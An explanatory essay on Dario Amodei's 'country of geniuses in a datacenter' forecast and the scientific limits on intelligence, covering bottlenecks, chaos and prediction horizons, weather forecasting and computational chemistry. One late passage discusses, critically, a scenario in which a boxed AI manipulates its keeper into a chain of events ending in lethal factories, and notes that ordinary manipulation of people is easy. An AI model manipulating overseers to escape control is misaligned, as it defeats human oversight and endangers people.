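# The "country of geniuses in a datacentre" and the physical and scientific limits of intelligence

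## What the "country of geniuses" claim says

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is Dario Amodei's name for an artificial intelligence that outdoes the best human experts and runs as millions of copies. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the phrase in an October 2024 essay on what AI could do for health, poverty, government and work if all went well. In biology and medicine, for instance, Amodei expected decades of progress to fit into five to ten years.

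Forecasts like that depend partly on how fast computers improve and partly on how much anyone can learn about nature by thinking. Some physical systems cannot be predicted beyond a certain point, and some calculations would take longer than anyone could wait. Much of science also consists of facts that nobody could have worked out in advance, so people had to discover them by experiment.

### The definition

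*Machines of Loving Grace* uses the term "powerful AI" instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence", which Amodei thinks has gathered too much hype. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, from biology and mathematics to writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from scratch. Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.

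The system can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can use these to order materials or direct an experiment. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and works on its own, asking questions when something is unclear, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones.

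In Amodei's forecast, the computers that trained the model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. The copies can work on unrelated problems or together on one, and some can have extra training for particular jobs. The speed applies to reading, thinking and typing, and Amodei adds that slow software or the physical world may hold the system back. Most of the dispute over the forecast comes from that caveat.

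In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, to introduce the dangers of such a system. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the essay a sequel to the first, and Fortune (2026) led with its warning of the most serious national security threat in a century. Amodei now gave the country a population of 50 million, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. They appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. At that speed, the country would do the thinking of 500 million such people, provided that no work were duplicated. The tenfold figure is only approximate, though, since in the same sentence Amodei describes AI systems as running hundreds of times faster than humans.

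Amodei thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In a later interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take a year or two.

In 2026, Amodei responded to the objection that geniuses without bodies cannot do much. He said they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, speed up the design of new ones, and act through people, many of whom already work for someone they have never met. This is a better response to concerns about power than to concerns about science, because a technician who takes instructions from a genius still pipettes at the same speed, and the cells in the dish still take as long to grow.

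### Planes and pilots

Amodei rejects two extreme views of how much such a country could get done. The first is that the world would change within days or even seconds, because superior intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem almost at once. People who expect this call it the Singularity. Amodei replies that hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

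The opposite view is that extra intelligence would add very little, because real-world data or social obstacles already set the pace of progress. Amodei credits the writers Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, and he considers it wrong but not crazy. He says a large group of very able people would make much faster progress on hundreds of problems, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it.

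To find a middle position, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. Suppose an air force has 100 planes and 80 pilots. Each of the next 20 pilots puts another plane in the air. The 101st puts up none, however gifted, and the air force would do better to buy a plane. The marginal return to pilots has dropped to zero. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence, namely how much faster or better a task gets done when a little more intelligence is applied and everything else stays the same. If the task hardly improves, something other than intelligence has become the limiting factor.

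Amodei offers five such factors, as a guess:

- The speed of the outside world sets a minimum time for many projects, because cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- The need for data stops even clever people, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
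- Intrinsic complexity makes some systems so hard to predict that a very powerful AI would see only slightly further ahead than present computers do.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, ethics and habit, slow down or forbid things that are technically possible.
- Physical laws impose absolute bounds, among them the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computer must spend to erase a bit.

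Most of these limits weaken over time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments this year might use the time to develop a way of getting the same knowledge from cells in a dish. One that lacks accelerator data might help build the accelerator. Amodei therefore expects these limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first, and AI to find more and more ways round all of them except physical laws. For the same reason, Amodei plays down AI that improves itself. He thinks it will probably happen, but if intelligence is no longer what limits progress, more of it changes less than one might imagine.

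The argument is most open to attack here, from both sides. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubted that anyone could be confident the bottlenecks have no workarounds, given many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any subject. That is a fair point about confidence, but it gives no reason to think the workarounds are quick, and one that involves building an accelerator is not. The list of factors can't show how fast or slow progress will be without an estimate, for each field, of how long the workarounds take.

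### Thinkism and the replies to it

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, attacked the idea of an instant Singularity sixteen years before Amodei did, in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. Kelly was responding to a scenario then in circulation, in which an AI becomes smarter than humans, takes over the internet's idle computers within hours, solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails orders to laboratories that make peptides. Two days later, the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a nanomachine. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

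Kelly argued that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough. Nobody could learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it does not contain the answer. No super AI could think about every nuclear fission experiment on record "and then come up with working nuclear fusion in a day". Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expected fast simulations of cells to arrive, but someone would still have to check them against real cells, and those checks could go no faster than the cells themselves.

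Kelly's line about fusion depends on the words "in a day". He accepted that AI would speed up science, and hoped that it would do so significantly. His post seems closer to an early version of Amodei's list than a rebuttal of it, since both mention slow cells and missing accelerator data. The two writers differ on the size of the speed-up, which Kelly did not estimate.

Kelly's other versions of the argument are weaker against Amodei. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement in The Technium, adds imagination and persistence to the list of things that intelligence lacks, and says that the most innovative theories do not necessarily come from the smartest people. But Amodei counts creativity as part of intelligence, and software that works on a task for weeks is persistent. This answers Kelly's appeal to human qualities, but not the argument that data and time are also needed. Kelly (2017)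 later challenged the idea of superhuman AI itself, considering its rise a myth without evidence, according to the summary in Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*. The case against thinkism does not depend on this later view, because in 2008 Kelly saw nothing in the universe to prevent a machine as smart as a human, and probably nothing to prevent a smarter one.

*Think Twice* (2013) is the fullest answer to the 2008 post. It splits the dispute into how much data an intelligent agent needs to reach a given conclusion and whether experiments can go faster than humans run them.

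On data, the reply lists cases in which people had the pieces for a long time but failed to put them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but none flew until 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, dates from around 100 BC, and nothing of similar complexity followed for 1,400 years. The reply also cites a study in which half the people recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information.

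The historical cases are good evidence that knowledge can go unused, though they cannot show how much is unused now. The portrait is weaker evidence. Its viewers had seen Napoleon before, so they needed the 168 bits only to pick out a face they remembered. Nobody could work out a stranger's face from so few bits. A scientist choosing between known theories is in the position of those viewers, but one looking for a mechanism that nobody has yet imagined or measured may be closer to someone trying to work out a stranger's face.

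*Think Twice* proposes running experiments faster, using less material, running many at once, and choosing better ones. One automated system of the time tested 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A better mind might also learn from ten experiments what another would need a thousand to learn. *Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers arrived within six years, at perhaps three or four times the earlier rate of innovation. But the war effort brought together money, factories and equipment as well as talented people, so it is weak evidence of what intelligence alone can do.

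All four routes are real, but none of them removes the wait when each experiment depends on the last. *Think Twice* accepts that physical tests will still have to confirm any simulation, but concludes that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds. That follows only if the tests become as fast as the thinking. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Think Twice* pointed out that as civilisation speeds up, its slowest parts will hold it back. The reader's example was the Large Hadron Collider, since particle accelerators have no equivalent of the steady doubling that made computer chips cheap.

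*Limits of smart* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, imagines a Being with an IQ of 300 that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human but has only the resources you have. Dynomight assumes that it would soon solve mathematics, programming and philosophy, as far as they can be solved, because progress there needs only thought. It would forecast the weather a bit better. It would not have known who would win the 2024 American election, because the result depended on the intentions of millions of voters and the polls did not contain enough information about them. It probably would not complete physics or cure cancer. Every biologist whom Dynomight asked about cancer said no, on the grounds that biology is currently limited by experimental knowledge rather than intelligence.

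Sometimes the Being lacks fundamental knowledge, such as how a molecule behaves, which takes experiments to learn. Sometimes it lacks knowledge of a particular situation, such as the temperature everywhere in the atmosphere or which of a patient's cells have turned cancerous, which takes a network of instruments to measure. Nearly always, someone also has to move matter, which takes machines, and building those takes research and factories. This division is finer than Amodei's "need for data" and useful because a single discovery can settle a fundamental question, while situational knowledge goes out of date.

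Dynomight's setup is also more restrictive than Amodei's. The Being is alone and starts with an ordinary person's equipment, whereas Amodei's country has millions of members who can order supplies and direct laboratories, and it has five to ten years. Given time, Dynomight's scenario develops in a similar direction, as research improves robots, robots build factories, and the cycle gradually speeds up until it no longer needs people. Dynomight expects this to take substantial time and suggests thinking of superintelligence, at least to begin with, as a multiplier on economic growth.

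### Existence, use and speed

Whether Amodei's prospect is coherent depends on whether such a system can exist, whether its intelligence would be of much use on problems in the natural world, as opposed to mathematics or software, and whether progress would then come as fast as he forecasts. A person can consistently accept that the system could exist and reject the forecast speed, which was roughly Kelly's position in 2008.

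Existence is the least contested of the three on physical grounds. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, points out that the laws of physics allow minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep and can copy themselves. AI models have also come much closer to meeting the definition. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that they were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and by December they had solved some famous ones. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. They do not yet outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, but it would be odd to base the case against Amodei on the claim that they never could.

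How useful intelligence is against nature depends on how much room for improvement a task leaves. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* distinguishes tasks so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, from tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Extra intelligence would add little to either. Kaj Sotala, in a study of how capable AI might become, found real limits to prediction but thought that AI could still improve substantially on human performance. An AI could also reach a result by searching for it rather than predicting it. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* interprets Amodei as saying that there is no reason to suppose powerful AI would simply know the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, and that its intelligence would lie in how well it looked for one.

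An AI can speed up all the thinking in a research project and barely shorten the project. If scientists spend one week of a ten-week project thinking and nine waiting for cell cultures, an AI that does the thinking a hundred times faster cuts the total to just over nine weeks. A million copies of the AI could run a million such projects, given enough laboratories, but each would still take about nine weeks. To shorten them further, the AI has to reduce the waiting, by needing fewer rounds of experiments or finding a faster way to learn the same thing. Amodei believes it can do this often enough to fit decades of progress into years. Kelly and Dynomight doubt it can do so soon. Who is right depends on how much of the waiting in each field is unavoidable.

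## Chaotic systems and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. The weather, a pinball table and three bodies moving under one another's gravity are all chaotic. Amodei uses the three-body problem to illustrate intrinsic complexity, which he expects will limit even powerful AI to predicting only slightly further ahead than computers do now.

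The mathematics supports his view on the limits of prediction. Some writers also infer that intelligence can achieve little in a chaotic world, which is a much stronger claim.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose that someone measures the state of a system with a small error, δ, and then applies the exact laws of motion. In a chaotic system the error grows, on average, by the same factor in every unit of time. After a time t it has become

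δ × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which neighbouring paths separate. The inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, during which an error grows by a factor of e. The forecast fails when the error reaches the largest that the forecaster can tolerate, ε. Setting δ × e^(λt) equal to ε and taking natural logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(ε/δ)

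The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times. A forecaster whose starting error is a thousandth of the tolerance must reduce it to a millionth to double the horizon.

Knowing a chaotic system's laws perfectly doesn't remove the limit on prediction. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, studied the logistic map, a rule that takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. Errors double at each step, on average. Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann found an exact formula for the value after any number of steps, so nobody needs to calculate the steps in between. But the formula contains the term 2^n, where n is the number of steps, and this magnifies any rounding error in the starting value as much as n separate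 steps would. Angelidis and colleagues proved that each decimal digit in the starting value allows about 3.3 steps of prediction with either method. Sixteen digits therefore allow about 53 steps, whether the predictor is a pocket calculator repeating the rule or a mind that has solved the system completely.

### Pinball and the three-body problem

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, calculated the prediction horizon for a simplified game of pinball. The ball moves without friction among three round disks and bounces off them perfectly. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is at least 5 centimetres. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

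Two balls travel on parallel paths a small distance d apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk of radius R at slightly different points, where the directions the surface faces differ by an angle of at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles this difference, and the paths diverge at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R times as far apart as before. With Heninger's measurements, this factor is 5.

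If the initial error is the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, 12 bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it. In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A measurement 1,000 times finer extends the horizon by ln 1,000 divided by ln 5, or about four bounces.

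More precise measurement cannot keep adding predictable bounces for ever, because quantum mechanics rules out a perfectly precise start. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainty in an object's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum has a minimum value. The more exactly the player fixes the ball's position, the less definite its speed and direction become, and an error in direction grows from bounce to bounce just as an error in position does. Treating the ball as a quantum wave from the outset does not help either. Heninger points out that the centre of the wave would follow the ordinary path while its width grew at the Lyapunov rate. A bounce or two after the twelfth, the wave would cover the whole table, and the theory would give only the odds of finding the ball in each place.

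Heninger puts the quantum limit at about the width of an atom, which is too coarse for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the trade-off between position and momentum starts to matter at roughly 10^-17 metres, which would allow about 22 bounces to be predicted. That starting error is ten million times smaller than Heninger's, but it adds only ten bounces to Heninger's limit of 12. In practice, the disks have rough surfaces and their atoms vibrate with heat, so even 12 is generous for a real table.

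The three-body problem behaves the same way. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, simulated one example with starting positions accurate to 10^-10 metres, and the forecast stayed accurate for 1,865 seconds. With positions accurate to 10^-35 metres, about the smallest length that physics allows anyone to measure, it stayed accurate for 10,394 seconds. Measuring 10^25 times more finely made the forecast last 5.6 times as long. At that rate, measuring 1,000 times more finely than in the first case would extend the 31-minute forecast by about 17 minutes.

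### Machine-learning forecasts of chaos

Computers can also forecast a chaotic system without its equations, by learning from a record of its past. Researchers usually measure a forecast's success by how many Lyapunov times pass before it strays too far from the truth. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) tested 24 methods on 135 simple systems, and the best averaged about 14 Lyapunov times. Entrants in a 1991 competition had aimed for about one, and five was typical before large machine-learning models came into use.

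Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, predicted much further ahead in Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 and that has become the standard test. Earlier methods had reached at most 13 Lyapunov times. Theirs reached 36, and 105 when they stored each number in the data with 512 binary digits instead of the usual 64. They fitted polynomials to the data by least squares, a nineteenth-century technique, but with very high powers and very precise arithmetic. Even at ordinary precision the method reaches 21 Lyapunov times. Like the hot-air balloon in *Think Twice*, it could have been invented earlier. Schötz and Boers remark that nobody published it for nearly two decades after suitable computers became common.

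The method's figure of 36 is almost exactly the maximum that the horizon formula allows for 64-bit data. A 64-bit number is accurate to about one part in 2^52, and the natural logarithm of 2^52 is about 36. The method's errors early in the forecast were about a billion times smaller than those of the previous best methods, but its forecasts lasted less than three times as long.

These records also depend on simulated data with no measurement noise. When Schötz and Boers started from less precise data, their method did only as well as a program that had the true equations. If instruments measured each quantity to one part in a thousand, the formula would allow six or seven Lyapunov times. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers test forecasting methods, counts a horizon of about one Lyapunov time as a good result and notes that horizons above ten have come only from noise-free benchmarks.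 The horizon also depends on how much history the forecaster has and how strictly the test defines failure. In *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026), the best method averaged just over one Lyapunov time across 135 systems, given about three Lyapunov times of history and a fairly strict test.

For simple systems, machine learning has more or less solved the problem of not knowing the laws, but it can't supply the digits missing from the measurement of the starting state.

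### Weather and the two-week limit

Weather forecasters have incomplete data on the present atmosphere and imperfect models of how it changes. The idea that they can't predict the weather more than about two weeks ahead goes back to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

The horizon formula on its own sets no final limit. If errors in the atmosphere doubled every day whatever their size, every thousandfold improvement in measurement would add another ten days to the forecast. In 1969 Lorenz argued that these gains would shrink toward zero, because the atmosphere contains motions of every size and the smallest ones change fastest. An error in forecasting a gust of wind soon ruins the forecast for the cloud around it, and later the forecast for the storm around the cloud.

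Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes a week to spread from storms to the global weather pattern, half a week to reach storms from eddies one size smaller, a quarter of a week to reach those eddies from the next size down, and so on. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … weeks, which never exceeds two, however small the eddy in which the error began. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. It is a harsher limit than the one in pinball, where finer measurements let us predict more bounces until we reach the limits set by quantum mechanics.

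Later studies have moved the limit only modestly. One found that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Simulations that compare two almost identical atmospheres put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that affect the exact figure.

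Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran GraphCast forward from the recorded state of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020 and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. Then they calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, changed them all slightly, and ran the forecast again, up to 100 times for each stretch of weather. They fitted two days of weather first, then five, and so on, up to 14 days for 732 starting times and up to 32 days for 61 of them.

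At ten days, the adjusted forecasts averaged 86% less error than the originals, and every one of the 732 improved by at least 77%. The longer runs stayed useful, by the usual standard, for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33 days. The adjustments were no larger than the errors that such records of the atmosphere normally contain.

This was not forecasting, because the procedure needed the following month's weather to find the starting state. Similarly, a pinball player with a film of a whole game could work out the exact launch that produced it, but would be no better at the next game. Vonich and Hakim say they showed only that such starting states exist, and that nobody knows how to find them in time to use them.

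It is also doubtful that the adjusted states were closer to the truth. If they were, they should have improved other models' forecasts about as much as GraphCast's. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, the largest reduction in its error was 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Part of that gap comes from differences in the two models' inputs, but much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

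In a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, again using the later weather. By tuning about 90,000 numbers in the model, they cut the error at ten days by the same 86%. This makes the original result harder to interpret, because if two such different changes work equally well, the improvement can't show that either corrected a real mistake.

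Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starting states' benefit to GraphCast fell from 79% to 31%, while their benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. The 31% and 21% figures are probably a better guide to how much forecasts would improve with more accurate knowledge of the atmosphere, although the two models may share some errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

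GraphCast is chaotic, but it lacks the very fast growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument rests. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that other AI weather models also lack it, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They then tested networks on an artificial system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on all the data.

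Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time lasted 2.0 days, and its small errors grew much more as a butterfly effect would predict. (It also takes 24 times as many steps, and so has more chances to go wrong.)

Vonich and Hakim suggest that tiny errors may have little influence on large weather patterns in the real atmosphere either, in which case the two-week limit is too pessimistic. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the models learn the average effect of the small motions without inheriting their errors. Both explanations could be partly right, and we can't settle the question by fitting a model to past weather.

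Forecasters can predict further ahead by leaving out what changes quickly. *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) points out that, under the horizon formula, reducing either the initial error or λ extends how far ahead a forecast can reach. Reducing the error takes better instruments. One way to reduce λ is to predict something that changes more slowly, and choosing what to predict takes insight. In *S2S-JEPA* (2026), Dong and Mengaldo built a model that forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matched the leading physics-based system, run by the European weather centre ECMWF, and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. Such a model can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month, but its forecasts may help a farmer or a water company.

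### From "unpredictable" to "beyond intelligence"

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes from a three-body simulation that superintelligent machines may be barely more capable than people. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it, and it finds that vast gains in knowledge produce only modest gains in foresight. Yet the paper's own examples suggest that a small lead in foresight can be a large advantage. It says that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading, and that a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time will win 60 to 70% of games.

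Humans also live in this chaotic world, and they have reached the Moon and survived winters in Antarctica. If goals require plans, plans require prediction, and chaos prevents prediction, then those achievements should have been impossible, so the argument rules out too much. To show that chaos leaves nothing for a greater intelligence to do, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that exist.

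By one estimate, learning to predict the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of data, but current AI models do it with about 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the estimate assumed forecasters would look for a past day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. People mistook the limits of one method for a limit on what could be learned from the data.

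Heninger and Aysja Johnson make a more careful case in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts. They claim a low ceiling on performance only for certain predictions, and accept that AI could do much better than humans at many other tasks. That much is right, and compatible with nearly everything Amodei expects. One reader replied that an AI equal to ten trillion unusually able people, each working at a hundred times human speed, would not be omniscient either.

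Heninger and Johnson also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when its path does not. The molecules in a bottle of air collide chaotically, so nobody could say where one will be a second from now, but the air's pressure is easy to calculate. Machine-learning models can capture such statistics too. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, and its forecasts of systems outside that set were accurate in the short term and preserved their overall statistics. Most of what chemists and engineers want to know is of this kind, such as how strong a material is or how fast a reaction runs. When such a calculation fails, it is usually because it requires too much computation, not because of chaos.

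Statistical predictions of chaotic systems can also fail. In some systems the averages drift unpredictably, and in others the long-run behaviour depends on how the system started. A superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed, but AI Impacts is right that it could not recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

Another way to deal with chaos is to avoid it. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, and score most of their points where the motion is predictable. Engineers similarly design wings to keep the air flowing smoothly over them.

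People can also steer a chaotic system. Small pushes grow just as small errors do, so a controller who keeps measuring the system can get large effects with little force. The Apollo crews faced a three-body problem involving Earth, the Moon and their spacecraft, and handled it by correcting their course on the way. A pendulum balanced upside down will stay up if its pivot vibrates fast enough. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) acknowledges that people could even control the weather to some extent, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjusted their actions every day.

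Steering a chaotic system works only while someone keeps watching and correcting it. AI Impacts ridicules a familiar story in which an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper, who then speaks to a colleague in a slightly different tone, setting off a chain of events that ends in factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan that in advance, because some link in the chain would be chaotic. The same page puts the Lyapunov time of chaos in the brain at under a second, so where a brain behaves chaotically, even a perfect copy would soon diverge from it. This makes it harder to plan a person's exact behaviour, but it offers little protection from ordinary manipulation, which people already manage without simulating anyone's neurons.

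AI Impacts also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that greater intelligence helps less with long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails there and rules of thumb have to replace it. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are themselves hard to find, and that only the benefit of each further increase in intelligence declines. This benefit is Amodei's marginal return, and it falls at different points in different tasks. It is close to zero for predicting pinball between the disks after a dozen bounces, but still seems high for working out which slow features of the atmosphere to forecast.

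Chaos hinders science mainly by slowing it down. Researchers can study a system they can predict on a computer, as fast as the computer runs. When they have to steer the system instead, as with the turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor, they need sensors and controls that respond faster than the errors grow, and they have to work at the system's own speed.

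## When calculation costs too much to replace measurement

If scientists could calculate how every new molecule or material would behave, they would rarely have to make one and measure it. They have had the laws they need for about a century. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1929 remark by the physicist Paul Dirac that physicists completely knew the laws behind all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complex to solve. An AI can look up the laws, but it has the same difficulty solving the equations.

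The band gap of a crystal is a good test of how serious this problem is. It is a range of energies that none of the crystal's electrons can have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors depend on it too. Given the structure and composition of a crystal that nobody has made, how long would an AI need to calculate the band gap to within 1%?

### The exact equation

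The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, describes how electrons behave. Its solution, the wave function, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because electrons repel one another, nobody can solve the equation for each electron separately and combine the results.

The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. If the space around the atoms is divided into a grid with 10 points in each dimension, one electron can be at any of 1,000 points, two electrons have 1,000 × 1,000 possible arrangements, and 28 have 1,000^28, or 10^84. The wave function has a value for each arrangement. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a computer that stored one value on each atom would need the atoms of ten thousand universes to store the wave function.

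Energy sets another bound. By Landauer's principle, a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases, and this minimum depends only on the temperature. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) gives it as 2.8 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. Erasing 10^84 bits once would therefore take about 3 × 10^63 joules, while the Sun will emit about 10^44 joules in its lifetime.

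Both figures can be reduced. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving electric charge without erasing anything gave off much less heat. A computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid most of the energy use, but it would still need the memory. The memory figure falls because electrons are identical, so a program need not store arrangements that differ only by a swap. That cuts the 10^84 numbers to about 10^62. But 10 points per dimension is much too coarse for a useful answer, and using 20 raises the total to about 10^87, even after this reduction.

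### Cheaper methods and their errors

Physicists therefore use density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wave function with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point. On the same grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers to describe instead of 10^84. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that DFT is exact in principle, because a rule gives the energy of any molecule or material from its density alone. But nobody knows one part of that rule, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the electrons' quantum interactions. Researchers have proposed hundreds of approximations to it.

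The simplest approximation used in density functional theory (DFT) is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform cloud. It is fast, but it underestimates band gaps by about half, according to *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025). A more accurate method, GW, usually starts from a DFT result and corrects it. G describes how an electron moves through the material, and W describes how strongly electrons repel one another after the surrounding electrons have weakened the force.

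The cost of standard DFT grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of GW as the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute for a DFT calculation on 100 electrons, and the two methods differ only in how their costs grow:

| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Computer scientists count DFT and GW as efficient because their running times grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, not exponentially. Even so, a GW calculation for 10,000 electrons is impractical in this example. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only ten times as many electrons with DFT in the same time, and 5.6 times as many with GW.

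The extra computation doesn't give 1% accuracy either. *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory* (van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, 2006) tested a version of GW that repeats the correction until the answer stops changing. Gallium arsenide, a common semiconductor, has a measured gap of 1.52 electronvolts (eV). LDA gave 0.21 eV and the new method gave 1.77 eV. For titanium dioxide, the new method gave 3.78 eV, and the measured value was about 3.1 eV.

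Großmann and colleagues wanted to compare newer versions of GW with the best DFT functionals on 472 solids, but the computing time required forced them to leave out crystals with large repeating units. They tried the most accurate version only on the 171 solids with six atoms or fewer in the unit, and got results for 101. The whole project took several million processor-hours. On the 94 solids that every method could handle, the best GW version's band gaps were off by 0.30 eV on average, and those of two leading DFT functionals by 0.58 and 0.82 eV. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 eV, so 1% accuracy would mean an error of about 0.01 eV.

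Some of that 0.30 eV comes from bad measurements. For barium oxide, the calculation gave 4.07 eV, while the experimental value in the data set was 4.8 eV. Großmann and colleagues found two older experiments that agreed with the calculation, and signs that the newer sample's surface was contaminated. The best calculations can therefore already show which measurements need repeating.

However, these methods are sometimes right by luck, because their errors cancel. The best method gave a band gap of 5.64 eV for diamond, close to the measured 5.5 eV. It ignores the vibration of the atoms, which should lower the gap by about 0.4 eV, but another error happens to lower it by nearly as much. When Großmann and colleagues started a version of GW that needs less computation from a better DFT functional than LDA, its results got worse, because the errors no longer cancelled so well. If a method's success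 depends on cancelling errors, nobody can be sure that it will work on a new kind of material until someone measures a few examples.

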